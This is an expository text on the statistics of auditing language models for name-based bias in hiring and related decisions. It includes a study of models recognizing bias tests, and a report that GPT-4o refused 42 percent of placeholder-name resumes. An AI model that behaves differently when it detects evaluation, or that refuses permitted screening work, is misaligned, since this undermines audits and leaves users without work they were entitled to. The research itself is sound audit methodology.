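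Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they paired each of 12 profiles from Morla and colleagues' benchmark with 40 names. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked it in a set of four with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four profiles differed in quality, which disguised the test's purpose. Each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

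The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). With that many tests, one or two would probably reach the usual 5 percent significance level by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest $k$ with

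$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{36}\times 0.05.$$

The comparisons with the $k$ smallest p-values then count as findings. None of the 36 comparisons qualified. The table shows the hiring results for Black and White applicants, where positive numbers mean that Black applicants were favored.

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
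| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking, original sample | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Ranking, with added data | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

In the main test, the Black–White difference in hiring changed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking. The interval, from −0.15 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

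A null result is useful only if the test could have detected an effect. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The method clearly works for large gaps, but these results don't show that it can detect the small ones in dispute.

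The researchers' better evidence is an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. They set that size in advance at 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, both taken from Lukk. If the 90 percent interval lies within those limits, an effect that large is unlikely. The hiring ratings only just passed, with a bound of 0.084 points. The original ranking sample was too small, so after seeing the result they added 600 sets of applicants to the first 150 and got a bound of 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty of the published size.

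Lukk found the clearest reversal for Asian applicants, but Vohra and Ravikiran's main test and tight bound concern Black applicants, for whom Lukk found no ranking penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate for Asian applicants in hiring also shows no reversal, but its interval is wide, from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations.

A small rating advantage for Black applicants is also quite plausible. The estimate was positive in four of the five models. The advantage was similar in lending, at 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074), but almost absent in triage. When two models were allowed to reason before rating job applicants, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

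The same five models also judged Lukk's original aid appeals. Both published effects reappeared in the same direction, but their intervals included zero. Something about the aid appeals may therefore cause the reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran also suggest that part of the reversal may come from forcing models to put applicants in a strict order, which their own rankings didn't require.

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that listing order matters more than race or gender. The order effect is much smaller than the one Rozado found, perhaps because these models are newer, the candidates differed in quality and the prompt allowed ties.

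### A wording effect that wasn't there

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested two rewordings of the hiring instructions. With one of them, an error in how they had assigned the names made Black applicants appear to score 0.32 points lower than White ones, which would have been by far the largest demographic effect in the study.

The smaller wording test didn't combine every application with every name. It had 12 applications and 40 names, both multiples of four. A schedule that steps through the two lists together gives the first application only names 1, 5, 9 and so on, so each application gets a quarter of the names. As a result, Black names were paired with weaker applications. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names 3.39, a gap of 0.43 points.

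When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording on the racial gap shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 points, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.06. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number of names from each group, and again found no effect of the rewording. Asking the models to submit their decisions through a software function instead of as text made no clear difference either.

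This is the same kind of confound as in the invented example of the nurses' job titles, where a difference between resumes looked like a response to names. A matched design in the main experiment doesn't guarantee balance in a smaller follow-up test, so researchers need to check each subset separately.

### When a model recognizes the test

An audit may also get unusually careful answers because the prompt looks like a bias test. Four identical resumes with names from four racial groups are an obvious clue, and developers train models to avoid discrimination.

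Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among applicants for aid. When the applicants' appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it did so in only 2 percent of cases. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap rose from $25 to $102. These averages count the size of each model's gap but not its direction, so random variation makes them larger. Appeals about different situations probably produce more random variation, which may explain some of the increase.

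Lukk considers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect an audit, respond to the prompt's resemblance to bias tests in their training data, or be right to treat identical needs equally. In support of the first two, Lukk notes that the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise similar appeals gave different causes for the hardship, such as a layoff or drinking. But the cause of someone's hardship might reasonably affect a decision about aid, so changing the cause isn't a fair comparison with changing the name.

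As a better control, Vohra and Ravikiran included sets of four copies of one application that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models ranked the applications in every one of these sets as tied, just as they did in every set that differed only in race. This suggests that the models gave ties because the qualifications were identical, not to protect particular groups. Ranking identical applications therefore gives no information about bias when the prompt allows ties.

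The researchers then showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models identified as a fairness or bias test.

| What the model had judged | Multiple choice | Own words |
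| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical applications, different races | 100 | 89 |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100 | 89 |
| Different applications, different races (disguised audit) | 70 | 2 |
| Different applications, no demographic contrast | 74 | 5 |
| A single application | 10–96, depending on the model | 0 |

The multiple-choice question greatly overstates recognition in the disguised audit, because it suggests the answer. The models chose "fairness test" for the disguised audit at rates from 33 percent for Qwen3.5 to 100 percent for Gemini and Kimi K3, but they chose it at least as often for sets with no demographic contrast. The open question may understate recognition, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored the answers with a keyword rule they hadn't validated.

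Neither question shows how the model made its original decision. The hobby sets also looked like fairness tests to the models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of seeing identical applications. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the applications the same and varying only how much the instructions resemble a test.

### Adding realistic details

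The prompts in Vohra and Ravikiran contained little besides the applications and a short instruction. A real employer might also describe the company and how selective it is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding such details can produce large gaps between groups in models that otherwise seem fair.

The study used 111 real information technology resumes, changed the names and pronouns, and asked the model whether to interview each candidate. The simple prompt described the task and included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The realistic prompt kept that instruction and added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows the results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favor Black candidates.

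| Model | Said yes, simple (%) | Said yes, Meta (%) | Racial gap, simple (points) | Racial gap, Meta (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87 | 40 | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86 | 53 | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 | 68 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 49 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 59 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93 | 83 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95 | 80 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

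The gender gaps favored women and were generally smaller, such as 6.8 points for Mistral.

The added details also made the models much more selective, so part of the change may be a ceiling effect. Under the logistic model, Mistral's drop in acceptance from 87 to 40 percent would by itself roughly double the gap. Mistral's actual gap grew about sixfold, and Claude's grew even more in relative terms despite a smaller drop in acceptance. The ceiling effect seems to explain only part of the increase, although the logistic model is crude. Testing neutral text of the same length would help show whether the company details matter or any long addition would have the same effect.

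Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but they found gaps of similar size after removing that language. The models also favored Black and female candidates when the prompt described a job at Palantir in Texas.

The racial gap also varied with the wording of the anti-bias instruction. With the Meta description, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under an instruction that warned against discrimination in either direction, and 14.9 points under one that told it to check for hidden assumptions. The second instruction also told the model to question requirements that might exclude protected groups, which could encourage a preference for those groups.

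Asking for a short explanation before the decision reduced the gap but didn't reliably remove it. With the Meta description, Gemini's racial gap fell to about zero, while GPT-4o's fell only to about 4 points. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the gaps were 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. The explanations didn't help detect the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 resumes when the candidate's demographics changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

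The researchers reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They compared average activations for texts about different groups to find one direction associated with race and another with gender, then moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This brought the racial gaps in the four open models close to zero. Because the directions came from a separate set of texts, this is decent evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to some unrelated feature of the names. But the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 points and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 3.7.

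*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) later used the same resume dataset with seven models, three of which the earlier study hadn't tested. The models gave reasons before deciding, and the researchers looked for influences that those reasons rarely cited. They found such a bias in favor of women in five models and in favor of Black-sounding names in five, mostly of 3 to 5 percentage points. They think the gaps are smaller than in the earlier study because the models reasoned first.

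The study also calls its figures lower bounds because its statistical tests were strict. This is true of the number of biases it found, but not necessarily of their size, because keeping only significant results tends to exaggerate the remaining effects. The study supports the direction of the original result, but it doesn't retest the effect of company details because it used a single job description.

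Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether an anti-bias instruction works in Japanese. Five models scored 60 resumes in a standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, under 12 male and 12 female names. Resumes with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made little difference overall, although the gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek and grew in Llama. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. But when a placeholder replaced the name, GPT-4o refused to answer 42 percent of the time, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

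## Telling a name effect from noise

A screener that ignores race can still score Emily above Lakisha on a particular resume, because its scores vary from run to run. An audit has to show that changing the name affects the score more than rerunning the same resume does. It also has to show that the changes favor the same group across many resumes. A screener can react strongly to individual names without favoring any group, or it can favor one group too slightly to detect on any single resume.

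### Counting the pairs that disagree

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo returned yes for only the White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided.

The test ignores the 22,628 pairs in which both applicants got the same answer, since they don't favor either name. If race made no difference, each of the other 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With $b$ pairs favoring the White name and $c$ favoring the Black name, the test statistic is

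$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(510-1)^2}{1396}\approx 185.6$$

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5 percent of experiments, and a value of 185.6 or higher in fewer than 1 in $10^{40}$.

Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. The standard error of the 2.12-point gap is about 0.15 points. It would have been about 0.46 points if the White and Black names had been on unrelated resumes and the model had accepted half of the resumes.

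Random changes in the model's answers weaken McNemar's test but don't bias it, because they are equally likely to favor either name. If noise had added another 1,000 disagreements, 500 in each direction, the gap would still be 2.12 points, but the test statistic would fall to about 108.

The flip rate is more vulnerable to noise, which can only raise it. Gao and colleagues ran each application once at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word, and treated the decisions as deterministic. But Nghiem and colleagues point out that current systems can vary even at this setting. Noise may therefore explain some of the 5.8 percent of pairs with different answers, but it is impossible to tell how many without reruns.

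### Several pairs from one vacancy

McNemar's test treats every pair as independent evidence, but Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 vacancies. Something in a vacancy might make the model favor White names in all four pairs, and in the extreme case the four would provide no more evidence than one.

If the differences within pairs have a correlation of $\rho$ for the same vacancy, and each vacancy has $m$ pairs, the variance of the average gap grows by a factor of

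$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With four pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the standard error about 1.6 times as large.

Clustered standard errors allow for correlation between pairs from the same vacancy by treating the vacancy as the unit. Gao and colleagues also used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 vacancies at random from their sample, allowing repeats and keeping each vacancy's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. The middle 95 percent of results from 2,000 such draws ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. A calculation from the pair counts that ignores clustering gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering had almost no effect on the interval here.

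*Can AI Judge You?* reused a few resumes many times. It called each model 20 times for each of 210 resumes, which were variants of only 14 originals. The repeated calls make the average for each resume more precise, but they provide no evidence about any other job.

### Many models and many groups

At a 5 percent significance level, a test for a nonexistent effect gives a false alarm one time in 20. With 14 such independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51 percent. Comparing every pair of eight race and gender groups takes 28 tests per model, or 112 tests across four models. If names have no effect, those 112 tests will produce an average of 5.6 false alarms.

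The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so the correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036. The gaps for two of the newer models, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, are then no longer significant, while the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo remains significant by a wide margin.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, which makes it strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of findings that are false, so it misses fewer real effects. With either correction, researchers have to decide which tests to count together, and that choice can change the result. Morla and colleagues report four significant results with their final choice. Their original plan would have given six, but it counted some overlapping data twice. A stricter correction that allows for any dependence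 between tests leaves three.

A statistically significant result can also be too small to matter. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, names changed the average length of a summary by at most 0.71 tokens (roughly words), out of about 85 to 120. The study used nearly a million summaries, so even this small difference was significant for all four models.

### Running the same name again

Researchers measure the noise by submitting the same resume under the same name at least twice. Suppose a resume scores 74 points under the name Emily and 71 under Lakisha. If it scores 70 when resubmitted under Emily, the 3-point difference is very weak evidence of a name effect.

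The comparison has to be like for like. A common mistake is to take the highest and lowest scores across all the names and compare their difference with the difference between two reruns. The highest of eight scores will usually be well above the lowest even if all eight come from the same distribution. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected differences are

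$$E|X_1-X_2|=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.13\sigma,\qquad E(\max-\min\text{ of eight})\approx 2.85\sigma.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores from two reruns differ by 2.3 points on average. With eight names that have no effect, the highest and lowest scores differ by 5.7 points on average. An auditor who compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that names matter two and a half times as much as noise.

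The problem doesn't depend on a normal distribution. Morla and colleagues give a general formula for the expected spread of $k$ scores drawn from any distribution with cumulative distribution function $F$ and a finite mean:

$$E[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k\big]\,dx$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that $x$ lies between the lowest and highest scores, because it excludes the cases where all the scores fall on the same side of $x$. Adding another score never narrows the spread.

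The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a screener returns yes at random 10 percent of the time, two runs differ 18 percent of the time, but eight runs include both answers 57 percent of the time.

### AgentFairBench's correction

Morla and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier draft of their AgentFairBench paper. They had compared the spread across six names with the difference between two runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. But with six names and normally distributed noise, the expected ratio is 2.25 even when names have no effect.

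Their correction compares the scores for six names with six simulated scores that contain only noise. They estimate the noise from repeated calls and scale it separately for each applicant profile, since the model scores some profiles more consistently than others. Across 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, the faulty comparison put 32 above the noise floor and the corrected one put 10 above it.

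The corrected ratio is still unreliable when a model's scores hardly vary between runs, because the denominator is close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of 17 in one hiring test, with an interval from 5 to 56. In five other tests it repeated every score exactly, so there was no ratio to calculate. When a model is that consistent, any score difference between two names on the same resume comes from the names, but it may be a reaction to one particular name instead of to the group.

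The corrected floor may also be too high in some tests, which could hide a real name effect. In 11 of the 34 tests in the main analysis, the entire interval for the ratio was below 1, meaning that scores for six different names were more similar than expected from noise alone. If the noise is the same for every name, a real name effect can only widen the spread, so the true ratio shouldn't be below 1. One possible reason is that the researchers collected data in both June and August, and repeated calls made months apart may reflect changes in the service that calls made in a single session don't. But that wouldn't explain the low ratio in one test of Llama, which ran locally.

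Morla and colleagues therefore also used a randomization test, which doesn't need a noise floor. They shuffled the six group labels within each matched group 10,000 times. After each shuffle, they recalculated the average score for each label and took the difference between the highest and lowest averages as the test statistic. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, the difference under the real labels should be similar to those from typical shuffles. The spread within each matched group wouldn't work as the test statistic, because shuffling the labels never changes the group's highest or lowest score.

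The two methods disagreed in some tests. In two tests of Llama, one in hiring and one in lending, the spread was clearly above the noise floor, but no group did consistently better or worse. In the four hiring tests in which White men scored slightly lower, the spread was not clearly above the floor, but the randomization test found a consistent difference. The gap between the highest and lowest group averages in those four tests was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. An effect that small hardly widens the spread on one resume, but it can show up in an average over 24 resumes.

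### Which parts of a summary change with the name

Nghiem and colleagues kept only the summaries that had the required four sentences (three factual and one on the applicant's fit) and belonged to a complete matched group, which left 928,568 of the 982,656.

The factual sentences were broadly stable between groups, with the mix of analytical, managerial, technical and social content differing by less than 2 percentage points. Another model judged nearly all these sentences to be supported by the resume. A researcher checked 50 of the doubtful ones and found that 40 were acceptable paraphrases and only 3 contained made-up information.

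The researchers measured the fourth sentence's subjectivity and its agency, meaning how much the applicant seems to take the initiative. One Llama summary for a chief executive job mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. An automatic classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 for agency and the second 0.90. Most readers would probably see a much smaller difference.

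The researchers then ran every name twice. They called a change in agency large if it exceeded 95 percent of the changes between reruns of the same name, and measured how much more often name swaps than reruns produced large changes. This comparison is fair because each change, whether from a name swap or a rerun, is the difference between two outputs.

| Model | Reruns with identical agency scores (%) | Average change on rerun | Average change on name swap, most affected pair of groups | Large changes, name swap relative to rerun |
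| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.29–1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 1.39–1.52 |
| Gemma 9B | 77 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.60–1.77 |

The last column gives the range across the eight groups. In the three open models, a name swap clearly changed the sentence more than a rerun did, but the changes went in each direction about equally often. Swaps between the names of Asian men and White women affected Gemma most, with 4.6 percent producing a large change in one direction and 5.0 percent in the other.

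GPT-4o-mini's sentences changed the most when the name changed, but its ratio in the last column is the closest to 1 because they changed nearly as much when the name stayed the same. An applicant summarized by GPT-4o-mini faces more arbitrary variation than one summarized by Gemma, though less of it can be attributed to the name.

Rerunning identical text is also a weak baseline, because changing any word in the prompt might shift a nearly deterministic model's output more than a rerun does. For a claim about race, a better baseline would be swapping Emily for another White woman's name, but each matched group has only one name for each combination of race and gender.

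The paper's evidence doesn't firmly support its claim that the variation arises mainly in the fourth, evaluative sentence. The researchers report agency and subjectivity only for that sentence, so these measures can't show that the first three vary less. They compared word choice in all four, and in the open models, swapping the name reduced word overlap, relative to a rerun, at least as much in the third sentence as in the fourth. Names seem to affect the wording of later sentences generally, whether factual or evaluative.

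### The hiring simulation

To test whether such changes could affect decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read either the resume, the whole summary, or only the summary's fourth sentence. Each condition covered 5,000 matched groups of eight.

Eight names form 28 pairs. If $k$ of the eight versions pass a cutoff, each of them gets a different decision from each of the $8-k$ that fail, so

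$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

Suppose three versions score at least 6 and five score lower. The flip rate is then $3\times5/28$, or 54 percent. If only one version falls on the other side of the cutoff from the rest, the rate is 25 percent, and an even split gives the maximum of 57 percent. An average flip rate of 5 percent could therefore mean that one matched group in five has one such version and the other groups have none.

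The table shows the results for summaries written by Gemma, with a cutoff of 6. The spread is the highest of the eight scores minus the lowest.

| Judge | Text the judge read | Average spread (points) | Groups with a spread of 2 or more (%) | Flip rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Resume | 0.53 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
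| Gemma | Resume | 0.35 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Judgments based only on the fourth sentence were clearly the least stable. Adding the factual sentences removed most of the extra variation, and GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was lower with the whole summary than with the resume.

When GPT-4o-mini read the resumes, it gave Black and Hispanic women the highest average scores, about 5.66, and White men the lowest, 5.50. When it read summaries instead, the largest difference between groups fell to 0.04 points or less. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that summarizing replaces a bias in one direction with instability that favors no group. A simpler explanation for the bias disappearing is that the resumes show the applicant's name and the summaries almost never do, so the model usually doesn't know which group the applicant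 belongs to.

The instability isn't necessarily a name effect either. The researchers calculated these spreads and flip rates from the eight scores without subtracting a noise floor. If Gemma had summarized the same resume eight times under one name, some of the summaries would also have differed, and so would the judges' scores. The study already has two summaries for every name, so scoring both would be an easy way to estimate how much of the 8.8 or 10.2 percent is due to names.

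The test for differences between groups was also weaker than it could have been. Nghiem and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the groups as independent samples and ignores the matching between resumes. Differences between resumes can therefore hide a small name effect. A test that compared scores within each matched group might have detected such an effect.

Larger differences in agency went with larger differences in the scores. When GPT-4o-mini judged the fourth sentence alone, the predicted difference in fit was about 1.1 points larger for two versions that differed by 0.8 in agency than for two with the same agency. But agency and subjectivity together explained only 9 percent of the variation in the fit differences, or 17 percent when Gemma was the judge.

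### Why large name changes and rerun changes coincide

Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the model was unstable anyway on the resumes with large name-related changes. They flagged a matched group if any name swap produced a large change in agency or subjectivity, and separately if any rerun did. Depending on the model and measure, 72 to 88 percent of the groups flagged for name swaps were also flagged for reruns, compared with about 20 percent of all groups.

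The likely reason is that the model sometimes gives two wordings of a sentence nearly equal probability. A tiny numerical difference during a rerun, or a different name, can then change "able to direct staff" to "directed staff", and the rest of the sentence follows from that choice. When one wording is much more probable, neither change has much effect.

Part of the overlap is arithmetic. Suppose seven names get an agency score of 0.1 in both runs, while the eighth gets 0.1 in the first run and 0.9 in the second. The eighth name's score changes by 0.8 between runs, and in the second run it also differs by 0.8 from every other name's score. The researchers would flag this group for both kinds of change even if the jump had nothing to do with the name.

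The remaining 12 to 28 percent of groups can't be assumed to show a pure name effect, because each group has 28 chances to be flagged for a name swap and only eight to be flagged for a rerun. Comparing the spread of eight names with that of two reruns has the same problem. Running one name eight times and comparing all 28 pairs of outputs solves it.

Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers could use reruns to find fragile cases for a person to review, without guessing anyone's race. But one rerun per applicant would miss most of these cases. The 72 to 88 percent figure counts a group as flagged if any of its eight names changed on rerun, whereas an employer has only the applicant's real name. A large change is defined so that rerunning a single name produces one only about 5 percent of the time, while 22 to 29 percent of the groups had a large name-swap change. More reruns would catch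 more cases, but the researchers ran each name only twice, so their results don't show how many reruns an employer would need.

### Measures that hide a name effect

An audit can control noise perfectly and still miss a name effect if few of its resumes are near the screener's cutoff. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's resume an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. A screener that shortlists a resume missing three required qualifications is unlikely to reject one because of the name.

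Coarse scores can hide both noise and name effects. If a model gives only whole numbers from 1 to 5, rounding removes small differences between reruns and can make the noise look like zero. A name that shifts a resume's score just enough to round to a different number then seems to have a large effect compared with the noise.

Detailed scores can also mislead if researchers look for the most striking example. *Can AI Judge You?* found no significant average difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. But after two required qualifications were removed, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same job. The study tested 80 names on each resume. If noise is normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 80 scores differ by nearly five standard deviations on average, so noise alone could produce a few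 gaps like this. The gap could still be a real effect of these particular names, and rerunning both would help settle it.

### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

A yes-or-no outcome can also create a gap between groups that the screener values equally. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection to audits of human employers in 1993. Neumark explains it and proposes a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

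Suppose employers believe that Black and White applicants are equally good on average, but that White applicants vary more in qualities a resume doesn't show. If the resumes are weak, an applicant needs unusually strong hidden qualities to deserve an interview. Employers expect more White applicants to have them, so they call more White applicants. If the resumes are strong, the main risk is that an applicant's hidden qualities are unusually bad. Employers expect this of fewer Black applicants, so they favor Black applicants. The direction of the discrimination a researcher finds therefore depends on how strong the synthetic resumes are.

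In Neumark's model, an employer calls an applicant whose perceived productivity exceeds a threshold $c$. Let $\beta X$ be the value of the qualifications on the resume, $\gamma$ the amount by which employers mark Black applicants up or down, and $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_W$ the standard deviations of the unobserved qualities. If those qualities are normally distributed with the same average, the callback rates are

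$$P_B=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X+\gamma-c}{\sigma_B}\right),\qquad P_W=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X-c}{\sigma_W}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0, $\sigma_W$ is 1 and $\sigma_B$ is 0.8. For weak resumes, 1 unit below the threshold, the callback rates are 15.9 percent for White applicants and 10.6 percent for Black applicants. For strong resumes, 1 unit above it, the rates are 84.1 and 89.4 percent. The 5.3-point gap reverses even though employers never mark anyone down for race.

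Neumark's correction requires resumes of different quality. A qualification should raise callbacks less for the group with the larger hidden variation, because the resume predicts the result less well for that group. Suppose a better resume in the example is only 0.5 units short of the threshold. The White callback rate rises from 15.9 to 30.9 percent and the Black rate from 10.6 to 26.6 percent. On the scale inside $\Phi$, the White value rises from −1 to −0.5 and the Black value from −1.25 to −0.625. The ratio of the White rise to the Black rise, $0.5/0.625=0.8$, equals the ratio of the Black standard deviation to the White one. Multiplying the Black values by 0.8 makes them equal to the White ones, so the estimate of $\gamma$ is correctly zero. In practice, researchers fit all this at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the hidden variation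 differ between groups.

The correction is valid only if employers value each qualification equally for both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better resumes raised White callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 percent but Black callbacks only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent. Neumark's model can explain the smaller increase by larger hidden variation among Black applicants. But employers may instead give Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which is itself discrimination and would violate the assumption. With several qualifications, researchers can partly test the assumption, because a difference in hidden variation should shrink the effects of all the qualifications by the same proportion.

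In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten field studies with suitable data. In the labor market studies, just over half of the estimates of discrimination fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The housing estimates were robust to the correction. Corrected estimates tend to be less precise, because the method estimates more quantities from the same data, so the labor market result doesn't prove that the original findings were wrong.

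### Does the objection apply to models?

The mathematical part applies to any screener with a cutoff. Suppose a model's scores average 70 under both White and Black names, but their standard deviation between runs is 5 under White names and 4 under Black names. With a cutoff of 75, 15.9 percent of the White-named versions and 10.6 percent of the Black-named versions pass, the same rates as in the example with human employers. With a cutoff of 65, the Black-named versions pass more often. An audit that reported only decisions could therefore find bias in either direction, depending on the cutoff, even though the average scores are equal.

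The explanation based on beliefs is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has shown that their outputs reflect different assumptions about the amount of hidden variation within each race. A model might have learned such a pattern from human decisions in its training data, or names might affect its consistency for unrelated reasons.

Researchers can observe much more about a model than about an employer. Neumark notes that employers who see only identical qualifications should all make the same decision, so his framework has to assume some random differences between firms or errors in their judgments. Researchers can measure a model's variation directly by rerunning the same resume. Asking for scores as well as decisions shows whether a name changes the average score, the variation in scores or both. Resumes at several levels of quality, like those of Castleman and colleagues,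 show whether the gap changes direction between weak and strong applicants. They would also provide the data for Neumark's correction, although no model audit appears to have used it.

The basic finding of a matched audit holds despite this objection. If a screener reliably accepts a resume from Emily and rejects the same resume from Lakisha, the name has changed the outcome, whatever the reason. But the objection does limit how far an auditor can generalize from a gap measured on resumes of one quality, since real applicants may be much stronger or weaker.

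## What audits have found across occupations and models

Most recent audits find that language models slightly favor women on average, while the results on race differ in direction. But a screener that favors men for some jobs and women for others may look neutral on average.

### Fourteen models, one of them from 2023

In one of the widest comparisons of models, Gao and colleagues asked fourteen of them the same yes-or-no question about entry-level vacancies at large US firms. The prompt gave each vacancy's firm, job title, location and date, followed by the applicant's profile. It included no job duties, so the models had to judge fit mostly from the job title.

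The gender test used 48,048 pairs of profiles per model, twice as many as the race test. Each pair had one male and one female name of the same race. In the table, positive gaps favor White or male names, and negative gaps favor Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95 percent interval excludes zero.

| Model | Year | Said yes in race test (%) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
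| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40 | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
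| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58 | −0.40* | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
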